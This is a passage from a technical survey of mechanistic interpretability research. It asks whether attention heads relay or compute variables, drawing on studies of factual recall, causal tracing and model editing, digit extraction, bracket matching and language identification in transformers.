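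Chen and colleagues' evidence for routing comes mainly from one head. Its attention weights form blocks that match the classes. Its OV map has low rank, with 4 of its 32 singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) accounting for 95 per cent of the variance. The map's main directions line up with those the embeddings use for each class. They describe the map as a projection that keeps the relevant information about the inputs.

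Whether this counts as relaying depends on which variable we consider. Each input's class is already determined at that input's position, so passing it to the equals sign is relaying, even if the OV map recodes it or drops other details. But the product's class depends on both inputs, and no single earlier site determines it. If attention puts the product's class in the stream at the equals sign, it has computed that class under the information criterion.

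Addition could be enough for this. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for multiples of 3 and 0 for other numbers, and a head adds the two inputs' values. The total is 0, 1 or 2, and the product is a multiple of 3 whenever the total is at least 1. A linear readout with a threshold can therefore recover this part of the product's class straight after attention. The addition does not merge totals of 1 and 2, even though both indicate a multiple of 3, but an MLP could then merge them, as in the carry circuit.

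Chen and colleagues' measurements do not show that the head also selects a subspace for the product. In a one-layer model, the query at the equals sign is always the same, so each number's attention score depends only on that number. Scores that reflect each input's own class would be enough to produce the blocks. The OV map is fixed and lines up with all the classes, so it cannot send different products to different subspaces.

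The swap criterion remains untested here. Chen and colleagues call their evidence correlational and leave activation patching to future work. They also trained a network without attention, giving its MLP the two embeddings side by side. This network reached the same accuracy and generalised faster, so the task does not require attention to sort the inputs by class before the MLP combines them.

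## Factual recall: an answer assembled over many tokens and layers

In the modular addition networks, each input is one token and a single layer combines them. Recalling a fact spreads the work across more tokens and layers. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the landmark's name takes up several tokens, the words requesting its city come after it, and the answer, "Seattle", has to come from the model's weights. On the usual account, MLPs retrieve facts about the landmark and attention heads carry the right one to the end of the prompt.

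### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising. Instead of using a second prompt, they corrupt the original one by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually destroys the answer. They then restore one clean activation and measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back. For the Space Needle prompt, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3 per cent without noise and 0.1 per cent with it, according to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

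Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the name's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

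In a further test of what the MLPs add, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the name's last token but held the MLPs there at their noisy outputs. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention at its noisy outputs made no similar difference. An early state therefore can't produce the answer without MLP processing that a later state has already undergone. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs recall properties of the subject, which add up in the stream until attention copies them to the last position.

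In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested when information reaches the last position of a prompt by blocking that position from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words, which contain the request, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The request therefore reaches the last position before the information about the subject does.

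They then applied the model's final readout to the stream at the name's last token to see what it holds. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these words included "Marvel" and "Stark". Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at that position reduced this share by about 88 per cent in GPT-2 XL, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

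The last step is extraction. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction event whenever the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2 per cent of prompts had at least one such event, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP outputs. The attention figure fell to 30.2 per cent when the last position couldn't attend to the name, and to 31.5 per cent when it couldn't attend to anything except the name.

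In this account, early MLPs enrich the subject, the request reaches the last position, and attention heads then extract the attribute. The account may not hold for every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-based models, but finds that factual associations are more concentrated in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

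### Do the extracting heads relay or compute?

The answer depends on whether the variable is *the landmark's city*, which the subject alone determines, or *the requested attribute*, which also depends on the rest of the prompt.

GPT-J splits "Needle" into two tokens, "Need" and "le", so no single token identifies the landmark. Once early attention has gathered the pieces at "le", the state there identifies the Space Needle, and some function can map the Space Needle to Seattle. By the information criterion, the heads that joined the name have therefore computed the city before any MLP has recalled it. This result is odd because the function would have to contain the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

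The linear readout criterion is more useful here, because a small linear map can't hold a separate entry for every landmark. The experiment with frozen MLPs suggests that the early state isn't yet in a form that later heads can use. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) also cites earlier work that decoded facts linearly from the enriched state. Together these results suggest that the MLPs compute the landmark's city over several layers, so a head that reads it afterwards is a relay.

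Geva and colleagues argue that the heads do more than pass the attribute on unchanged. When they applied the final readout to the subject's state at an extraction event, the attribute's average rank was 999.5, whereas it ranked first in the attention output. This rules out copying the whole state, but not relaying. The head's weights may respond strongly to a direction that barely affects the final readout. An OV map that kept only the attribute would raise its rank in the same way, even though the subject's state had already determined the attribute.

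Attention heads may store some facts in their own weights. In 30.2 per cent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV map has the attribute among its top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. Such a head resembles a successor head. The test is approximate because it used the tokens' initial embeddings, whereas the heads read the enriched state. The heads do depend on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent when they received early-layer states of the subject instead.

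The requested attribute is different because each state in these models depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The state at "le" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or "opened in the year", so it can't fix the requested attribute under any of the four criteria. Information about the request reaches the last position, but the answer also depends on the subject. The heads that bring the subject's information there compute the requested attribute and also relay the landmark's city. Name movers similarly relay a name and compute the answer.

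It is less clear how the request determines which attribute is extracted. The request could change which heads attend to the subject, for example by activating a head that reads cities. But an extraction event is a property of a whole attention layer, whose output is the sum of all its heads. The right answer could rank first because one head selects the requested attribute, or because several heads that don't respond to the request all happen to promote that answer.

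### Partial answers that add up

Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this kind of agreement. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and split each head's direct effect on each logit into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the tokens that express the relation.

Some heads, called subject heads, get nearly all of their effect on the right answer from the subject. They extract the same kinds of attribute whichever one is requested, so on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads use the request and promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the last position also promote many answers of the requested type without favouring the right one.

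None of these contributions needs to identify the answer on its own. In the invented logits below, for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", each source favours two candidates equally, and Italy has the highest logit outright only when the sources are added together.

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
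| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Pythia's actual output on this prompt has the same pattern, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. Chughtai and colleagues also patched the top relation heads and found no drop in performance on average, which supports their claim that these heads don't depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggested that this was less true in larger models.

If the answer is a sum, choosing a single point where it is determined is rather arbitrary. In Pythia-2.8b, a relation head that promotes sports acts in layer 13, and a subject head that extracts basketball acts in layer 22. Suppose the final readout gives "basketball" only once both have written. By the definitions used so far, the later head computes the answer, because the linear readout criterion is first met after it writes. If the two heads swapped layers and wrote the same vectors, the total would not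 change, but the relation head would count as computing the answer. It makes more sense to say that the heads compute the requested attribute together, and to describe separately what each contributes.

Addition can't be the whole mechanism, however, for the same reason as in the argument about counting forward in months. Suppose one person was born in France and is a citizen of Italy, and another was born in Italy and is a citizen of France. A model has to give the country of birth and the country of citizenship for both people. If the subject and the relation contribute independently to the logits, then over the four questions the logits of the right answers have the same sum as the logits of the wrong ones. A purely additive model therefore can't give the right answer the higher logit on all four questions.

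The request must then change what the model reads from the subject, or the request and the subject must combine in a non-linear step. Chughtai and colleagues found subject heads whose attention depended on the relation. They also found that information about the subject had moved to the relation's tokens, where mixed heads read it. Their dataset never asks for two answers of the same type about one subject, so it doesn't test the difficult case. They do not claim to have found every mechanism, and they did not measure how much each one matters.

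### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing the model. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes one MLP's output weights so that the model gives a different answer about a subject, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. The edits worked well in the middle layers that tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

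Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit for each fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

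These figures partly reflect how easily ROME succeeds. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held in harder conditions, when they tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left room for tracing to explain more, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. That gain came on an artificial task that used the same kind of noisy input as tracing.

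One suggestion is that an edit can override information that other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible in a residual stream, where a strong enough write at one layer can outweigh what several others have added. Tracing is used to find states that carry the fact, but an edit can work anywhere from which a new value can reach the output. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that the edited component originally computed the fact.

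Later results complicate this finding but do not overturn it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream also worked in layers well past those with high tracing effects. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. Both papers compare layers or positions, while Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing could predict differences in editing success between facts. Tracing could therefore help identify layers that are generally good to edit without predicting how well an edit to a particular fact will work.

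Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, used it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B. The choice may not carry over to a later version of a model, though. *Moir* (2026) found that instruction tuning moved the tracing peak in a Qwen3 model from layer 8 to layer 14.

The wording of the prompt can also move the tracing peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Both prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and a model that can't look ahead computes the same states for both through the end of that name. The shift must therefore come from what happens later in the prompt or from the tracing procedure itself, such as its random noise, and not from the model recalling the fact at a different layer while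 reading the name. These are single examples, but they show that a tracing peak depends on how the model uses a state later in the prompt as well as on what the state contains.

### Joining the pieces of a word

Before a model can recall anything about a name, it has to join the name's tokens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, isolated a similar step with single words. They worked mainly with Meta's 32-layer Llama2-7B, taking words that its tokenizer normally keeps whole and splitting each into two tokens. They then used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, to compare the state at the second token, near the end of the model, with the state for the whole word.

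Some splits work much better than others. The split "po" + "or" reached a similarity of 0.91 with "poor", while "err" + "or" reached only 0.48 with "error". Busigin and Pinter made thousands of pairs, each with one successful and one failed split that shared a token. They copied one component's output at the second token from the successful run into the failed run, and measured how far the final state moved towards the successful word. A score of 100 per cent means the final state matched the target as closely as it did in the successful run.

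| What the pair shares | Example | Patching layer 1 attention | Patching an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | "po" + "or", "err" + "or" | 53 per cent | at most 28 per cent, at layer 2 |
| First token | "fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od" | 1 per cent | 53 per cent, at layer 1 |

Layer 1 here is the second layer, because numbering starts at zero. When the last token is the same in both runs, its embeddings are identical, so any difference at that position has to arrive through attention. The 53 per cent in the first row therefore shows that attention brings in information about the first token. A control that patched ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect, on a measure that suited both cases.

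When the first token is the same, attention reads the same content in both runs. Its output is therefore nearly the same in both and has almost nothing to transfer, which explains the 1 per cent without implying that attention is unnecessary. Busigin and Pinter measured an average similarity of 0.95 between the two attention outputs, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens. Most of the attention effect came from three heads, through the values they read. Changing their queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect. These heads therefore relay information about the first token, with little sign of the selection that lets name movers compute an answer.

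Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention transmits and the MLP composes, but the 53 per cent for the MLP is not enough to establish that it composes. In pairs that share a first token, an MLP that merely recoded "lder" would also carry information from the successful run, and a later layer could combine that information with "fo". In the other setting, the inputs to the MLPs differ only because of what attention has brought. Patching MLP outputs there still closed up to 28 per cent of the gap, so these outputs also depend on the first token. Together, the two settings make it likely that the early MLPs do compose, though over more than one layer.

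They also scaled the layer 1 MLP's output up and down. The match with the whole word changed smoothly, which they take as evidence against a discrete lookup. But they scaled the output after the MLP had produced it, so a lookup could also produce a smooth change.

The four criteria divide this case as they do the carry circuit. If the attention signal identifies the first token, the last position holds enough information to determine the word before the layer 1 MLP acts, so the heads have computed the word under the information criterion. The MLPs count as computing it only under a criterion that requires the word to be in a usable form. This is still a cleaner case than factual recall, because each kind of pair varies only one input.

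Both stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. In words split into three or more tokens, the middle tokens also passed information along. Corrupting all the middle tokens lowered the match by 9 per cent for three-token words and 21 per cent for five-token words. All of these words also have a single-token form, so it is still unclear whether the same process joins names that the tokenizer always splits.

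### Heads that carry an intermediate fact

Some questions require a model to recall one fact to find another. To name the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, a model has to get from Laver to Australia and from Australia to Canberra. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that carry the intermediate answer, called the bridge. They studied Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, using only questions for which the model knew both facts separately.

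Each head's score combined its importance for three questions. Importance for finding Australia from Laver, or Canberra from Laver, raised the score, while importance for finding Canberra when the question already named Australia lowered it. This should favour heads that pass on the bridge entity, Australia, over heads that only recall capitals. In practice, importance for the full two-step question, from Laver to Canberra, almost entirely determined the ranking, so the method separates the two kinds of head less well than its design suggests.

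Kim and colleagues excluded heads whose ablation didn't hurt performance. Of the 5,120 heads in each model, 70 in Llama and 42 in Qwen mattered in all five languages. Individual languages also had their own sets of heads, with very little overlap. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages harmed the answers 39 to 89 times as much as doing the same to random heads from the same layers. They then doubled the shared heads' outputs on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. In Llama, this corrected 36.9 to 51.7 per cent of the failures, depending on the language, compared with an average of 10.2 per cent for random heads. In Qwen, it corrected 12.0 to 34.8 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent.

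These results are good evidence that the shared heads help with two-step questions across languages, but weaker evidence that they relay the bridge. Kim and colleagues checked for the bridge only in the language-specific sets, by inserting a hidden state into another prompt and seeing whether the model named the right entity. The state came from the head's whole layer, so something other than that head could have written "Australia" there. One success in several trials was also enough to pass. The shared heads' outputs were about equally strong on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Doubling them may therefore have compensated for a fault elsewhere, which leaves open what information, if any, these heads relay.

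## What an attention route delivers: two experiments from 2026

Swapping only what one position supplies to another through attention tests what heads relay more directly than disabling or amplifying them does. The replacements come from donor prompts that each differ from the original in one variable. If the answer changes only when a particular variable differs, the attention route delivers that variable.

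### Extracting one digit

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a place $D$, counted from zero on the right. The answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

In base 16, for example, 255 has two digits, both worth 15, so the answer is 15 for $D = 0$ and $D = 1$, and 0 for $D = 2$. The numbers ran from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. On number-base pairs not seen in training, three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83 per cent correct.

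The formula suggests a sequence of steps: raise $B$ to the power $D$, divide $N$ by the result, round down, and take the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes for each quantity and scored them by $R^2$, the share of variance a probe explains. At the position of $D$'s digit, the probe for the power reached an $R^2$ of 1.00 in layer 0, and the probe for the quotient reached 0.96 in layer 2. The final answer was easiest to decode where the network writes its output, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 in layer 9. These results could mean that the network works out the quotient at $D$, sends it to the output positions, and takes the remainder there.

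The probes are weaker evidence for this than they look. When Darade and Thorat repeated them on networks with their initial random weights, the probes already decoded the intermediate quantities well, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the remaining gap to a perfect score. A regression directly on $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.50, so the untrained layers do make the quotient easier to decode. This is probably because random attention and MLP weights mix the prompt's tokens in many non-linear ways, and a probe with 384 coordinates can find a useful combination.

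A probe can also score well here without any division. When $D = 0$, the quotient is $N$ itself, which can be as large as 999, but at other places it is much smaller. In base 16, a readout that gave $N$ when $D = 0$ and 12 otherwise would have an $R^2$ above 0.99 over the full range of numbers. The state at $D$ certainly contains information about $N$, but a high $R^2$ doesn't show that it contains an exact quotient.

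### What leaves the position of D

In the test prompts, $D$ comes last, and only the output positions follow it. Anything stored at $D$ can therefore affect the answer only if the output positions attend to it. When Darade and Thorat blocked that attention in every layer, accuracy fell to 32.06 per cent. Blocking it in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91.04 per cent, but also blocking layer 1 reduced it to 35.06 per cent. In layer 1, the output positions read what layer 0 has left at $D$, before the quotient probe reaches its best score. But the quotient was already highly decodable by then, so the timing doesn't show what they read.

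To find out, Darade and Thorat used a form of path patching. They computed the keys and values that $D$'s position would supply on a donor prompt, and gave them only to the queries at the output positions. They left the residual stream at $D$ and everything else as in the original run. Each original prompt had three donors, each of which differed from it in one input and had a different right answer.

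| Input that differs in the donor | Network keeps the original answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
| $B$ | 100 per cent | 0 per cent |
| $D$ | 0 per cent | 99.84 per cent |

Suppose the original prompt asks for place 1 of 255 in base 16, and the donor asks for place 1 of 100 in the same base. The donor's quotient is 6.25, so if the route carried the quotient, the answer should change from 15 to 6. In the experiment, donors of this type never changed the answer.

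The swap replaced both keys and values, so the result shows that $N$ and $B$ did not affect the answer through what the output positions received from $D$ or how strongly they attended to it. The route relays $D$, which $D$'s own token fixes from the start. Since information can leave that position only through keys and values, the network apparently makes no use of the quotient stored there. $D$'s position meets the linear readout criterion for the quotient, at least approximately, but no head relays the quotient. The same is true of the leftover sum in the fresh-direction version of the XOR network, which no later component reads. Darade and Thorat's title uses "computed" differently, for quantities that the network uses to form its answer.

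Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotient might be at $D$'s position as a by-product. The network applies the same weights at every position, so the layers that combine the inputs at the output positions may produce similar quantities at other positions.

The training data may also explain the route. Darade and Thorat presented $N$, $B$ and $D$ in all six orders during training. Unless $D$ comes last, its position can't attend to both $N$ and $B$, so it can't hold the quotient. Sending the quotient from $D$ would therefore work in only two of the six orders, whereas sending $D$ alone works in all of them. A network trained on a single order might divide the work differently.

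### Where the inputs meet

If $D$'s position doesn't supply the quotient, the network has to combine the three inputs somewhere else. Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output positions, keeping an attention link between two positions only if removing it lowered accuracy. The reduced networks kept 28.33 per cent of the possible links and answered 93.40 per cent of the test prompts correctly. In these networks, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions through mostly separate links.

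The pattern was very stable. Of the 18 links that appeared in any of the three networks, 17 appeared in all of them. A link joined two inputs before the output positions in only three of 27 further checks that varied the search's thresholds. The evidence is weaker than for the route from $D$, because the reduced networks lost about six points of accuracy and other sets of links might work as well. Still, it suggests that the output positions compute the answer. How they do so is unknown, and the method could still involve a quotient.

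Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a similarly sharp handover in a larger model, Llama-3-8B, by copying residual streams between three-digit addition prompts. Up to layer 16, copying every position except the last made the model give the other prompt's answer about 99 per cent of the time, and copying the last position never did. From layer 17 on, the results reversed. Removing attention from layer 18 onwards barely affected accuracy, but removing it from layer 17 onwards reduced accuracy to about zero.

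Layer 17 therefore delivers what the last position needs, which could be either the two numbers or a sum already computed at an earlier position. Yan copied all the earlier positions together, so the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. If copying a single earlier position transferred the answer, that would suggest a finished sum.

### Cases in which a route delivers a computed value

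*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that swaps of this kind can transfer a computed value. If they never could, the null results for $N$ and $B$ would mean little. Researchers gave a language model a row of meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, before it had to answer. In one task, the model recalled a number and added another to it. The researchers then swapped the keys and values at the filler positions between prompts with the same addend but different facts.

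With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates. A dot itself contains nothing about the fact, so the model must have stored that information at the dots' positions earlier. But the output changed to the donor's answer only 13 per cent of the time, which suggests that the model also gets much of what it needs from other positions.

Stronger evidence comes from *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), which studies a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. The model follows chains of ten relations, such as from a person to an employer to a city. Replacing the contents of a subspace that encodes one intermediate entity redirected the final answer in 79 to 97 per cent of cases. In a control, the replacement came from another input that reached the same entity by a different route, and the answer did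 not change in more than 99 per cent of cases. The subspace therefore carried the entity and little else that affected the answer.

### Matching brackets

A variable can also help determine where a head attends without being part of what the head delivers. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of nested brackets. After "([{}", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]", because "[" is the last bracket still open. The main networks, trained on 20 types of bracket, correctly predicted 98.2 to 100 per cent of closing brackets whose matching opener was at least ten positions back.

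Linear probes partly recovered the nesting depth (correlation of 0.67 with the true values) and the distance between brackets in the tree of nested pairs (0.35). Removing the directions these probes used had almost no effect on accuracy. For distance, removing two such directions did not reduce accuracy, while removing two random directions reduced it by about 20 percentage points.

In networks trained on harder versions of the task, blocking the second layer's attention from the closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. Sharma and colleagues also changed an opening bracket to the wrong type and then restored the original state at the closing position. Restoring it just before the second layer's attention had essentially no effect, so the position did not yet hold the opening bracket's type in a usable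 form. Restoring it just after attention always worked, but this was guaranteed because no later step could reintroduce the error.

The head therefore delivers the opener's type. Like a name mover, it relays a value already fixed at the opener's position, and it computes which bracket to close when it chooses among openers.

Depth and distance, or directions that partly encode them, still seem to matter for the head's choice of opener. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the head's queries and keys, the attention weight on the right opener fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many dimensions they removed. The probes had read the output of the final layer, after the head had acted, so removing directions there can't reveal whether attention used them. The small effect of the main ablation shows that the later computation doesn't need these directions, but the network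 may still use them earlier.

This differs from the base-digit network, where the swap included the keys and donors with a different $N$ or $B$ still had no effect. Both studies used small networks trained on a single task. Even in such networks, the location of the mechanism can vary, as another bracket network did the matching in its first layer instead of its second.

### A variable that the prompt never names

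In a large language model, a variable such as the language of a passage has no token of its own. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how this variable reaches the end of the prompt in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. The prompt contains a table that assigns letters to four languages, then a passage in one of them, then a question. In one version, the model must give the letter for the passage's language. In a control version with the same table and passage, it must say whether the passage contains a question mark. The model answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly in both versions.

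Mazaheri read the model's internal state with the Jacobian lens, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in their work on a "global workspace" in language models. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the lens computes

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the final readout matrix, $N$ is the final normalisation, and $J_\ell$ is the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at layer $\ell$. It estimates which words a small change at layer $\ell$ would make the model more likely to say. As *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) explains, the average includes effects on later positions as well as the current one. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the simpler logit lens, which applies the final readout directly to the middle of the model.

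The lens is useful but approximate. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, replicates the core claims on the same Qwen model. It also warns that the lens will miss concepts with no matching token and produce false positives.

The language became much more visible through the lens when the question required it. One explanation, which Mazaheri calls admission, is that the language is already at the query position (the end of the prompt, where the model answers) and some component makes it readable when the task requires it. The other is that attention brings it there. One probe result seems to favour admission, although the base-digit network shows that a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information. A single linear probe, trained across four versions of the question, identified the language at the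 query position in every version. Even in the control, it chose correctly among 20 languages 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the same procedure with shuffled labels.

### The patching grid

Mazaheri tested the two accounts by patching activations from a donor prompt with a passage in another language. Each patch replaced the residual stream, an attention output or an MLP output at one layer. Mazaheri then used the lens to measure how far the name of the donor's language had risen in the ranking of all vocabulary words three to five layers later.

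The table gives averages over four ways of pairing prompts with donors. The first three columns of results use the logarithm of the rank, so a gain of 1 means the donor's language moved ten times closer to the top. The last column gives the stream's effect on the percentile rank.

| Patched layer | Stream | Attention output | MLP output | Stream, percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.0071 |
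| 21 | 0.063 | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.0031 |
| 33 | −0.021 | 0.010 | −0.009 | 0.0011 |
| 36 | 0.437 | 0.104 | −0.044 | 0.0073 |
| 39 | 1.908 | 1.618 | −0.400 | 0.0137 |
| 42 | 1.596 | −0.011 | −0.086 | 0.0228 |
| 48 | 0.908 | 0.064 | −0.004 | 0.1056 |

On the logarithmic scale, patching the stream at layer 39 had an effect 25 to 38 times as large as the largest found below the window, which starts at about layer 36. The lowest confidence bound on this ratio was 17. Patching attention's output at layer 39 had 85 per cent of the effect of patching the stream there, though this isn't strictly a share, because effects in a non-linear network don't have to add up. At layer 42, patching the stream still had a large effect but patching attention's output had none, so by then the stream was holding something that earlier layers had written.

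Inserting the layer 39 MLP's output from the donor run made the donor's language less visible, for unknown reasons. No MLP that Mazaheri tested inside the window had a positive effect, which counts against the idea that an MLP there turns a hidden value into a readable one.

The percentile column doesn't show the window because large improvements near the top of the ranking barely change the percentile, and the language is already near the top in the middle layers. Qwen's vocabulary has 248,320 tokens, so moving a word from 10,000th to 1,000th place raises its percentile rank by 0.036, while moving it from 100th to first raises it by only 0.0004. On the logarithmic scale, the gains are 1 and 2. Measured by percentile, layer 39's advantage over the shallower layers was only 1.1 to 2.7 times, and the confidence intervals included no advantage. A third measure, which compared the language's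 probability with that of equally common words, showed the window even more clearly than the logarithmic scale.

The profile was much flatter in the control version, where the effect at layer 39 was 4.2 times the largest effect below the window, compared with 30.3 times for the same donor pairing when the question required the language. The attention output at layer 39 had about a sixteenth of the effect. Since the passage and the table were the same, the question must influence how much the model brings to the query position. Mazaheri accepts that a gate could still act on attention itself, and rules out only a gate at the query position that reveals what is already there.

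### Measuring soon after the patch or near the end

The grid measures installation, which is whether a patched value is readable shortly after the patch. Measuring at a fixed point near the end tests survival, which is whether the value lasts until then. Suppose a head in layer 39 copies "Japanese" from the passage to the query position, regardless of what that position already holds. If a researcher writes "Swedish" at that position in layer 36, the lens may show "Swedish" in layer 37 but "Japanese" again by layer 50. A researcher who looked only at layer 50 might conclude that layer 36 couldn't hold the language. Mazaheri reports making this kind of mistake before separating the two measurements.

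When Mazaheri read the donor's language at layers 46 to 51, a patch at layer 33 had no detectable effect. About half the effect survived from a patch at layer 36, and nearly all of it from one at layer 39. Mazaheri concludes that the window has a lower edge because the effects of earlier patches don't survive, probably since later layers reread the original passage and restore its language. The grid only partly supports this, because the patch at layer 33 didn't make the donor's language readable even three to five layers later, so installation also seems to fail there.

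The late measurement helps answer an objection to the gathering account. An attention head can read its own position, so the attention output at layer 39 could in principle be unmasking a value that was already there. If so, swapping the stream at the query position in layer 33 should have given the head the donor's value to unmask, and the late readout should have shown that value, but it didn't. Mazaheri also patched the last twelve tokens together, checked the model's answers, and again found no effect up to layer 33. These results are better evidence against admission than the size of the attention effect alone.

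### From a readable language to an answer

The experiment on answers works like an interchange intervention. If the original passage is Japanese, the donor passage is Swedish, and the original table assigns V to Swedish, a successful swap should make the model answer V. Patching the stream at layer 39 raised the rate of the predicted answer by 30 to 40 percentage points over that of the other wrong letters, which is well short of the swap criterion. At deeper layers, the patches increasingly replaced the whole computation, and the model's accuracy fell to about 20 per cent by layer 48.

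Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, showed a similar effect on answers at about the same relative depth, but Mazaheri did not repeat the grid there.

Patching the attention output affected the lens readout much more than it affected the answer. At layer 39, patching the stream, the attention output or one important head moved the lens readout by amounts within 12 per cent of one another, but the effects on the scores for the possible answers differed by a factor of 7.4. Patching the stream produced the predicted letter in 29 of 80 pairs, while patching the attention output did so in one. Even patching all fourteen attention and MLP outputs from layers 36 to 42 had no clear effect on the answer.

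In the XOR network, swapping the MLP's output alone also failed, because the variable was in the sum of the components' contributions, not in any one of them. Something similar may be happening here, but outputs patched together from different layers may also be inconsistent with one another. Attention at layer 39 is the main source of what the lens can read, but not necessarily of what the model uses.

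It also remains unclear where attention gets the language from. Swapping the last twelve tokens of the passage had almost no effect at the query position, perhaps because every part of the passage reveals its language. Mazaheri did not use path patching to trace the route. The heads at layer 39 relay the language if a single position in the passage already fixes it, but they compute it at the query position if each position provides only partial evidence and the heads add it up. Mazaheri's preprint also has a single author and relies mostly on one model.

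## Two methods for telling sources from carriers

Swapping what an attention route supplies tests one named variable at a time. Two other methods are meant to separate the sources of information from its carriers on a larger scale. In the first, researchers check whether they can predict a feature from an earlier layer. In the second, they look for the components whose weights changed during training to produce a behaviour.

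### Predicting a later state from an earlier one

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fit a linear map between two layers. If $v_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$ at some token position, the operator predicts the stream at the same position $k$ layers later:

$$\hat{v}_{l+k} = T v_l + b.$$

They fit the matrix $T$ and the constant vector $b$ by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. They can also limit the rank of $T$.

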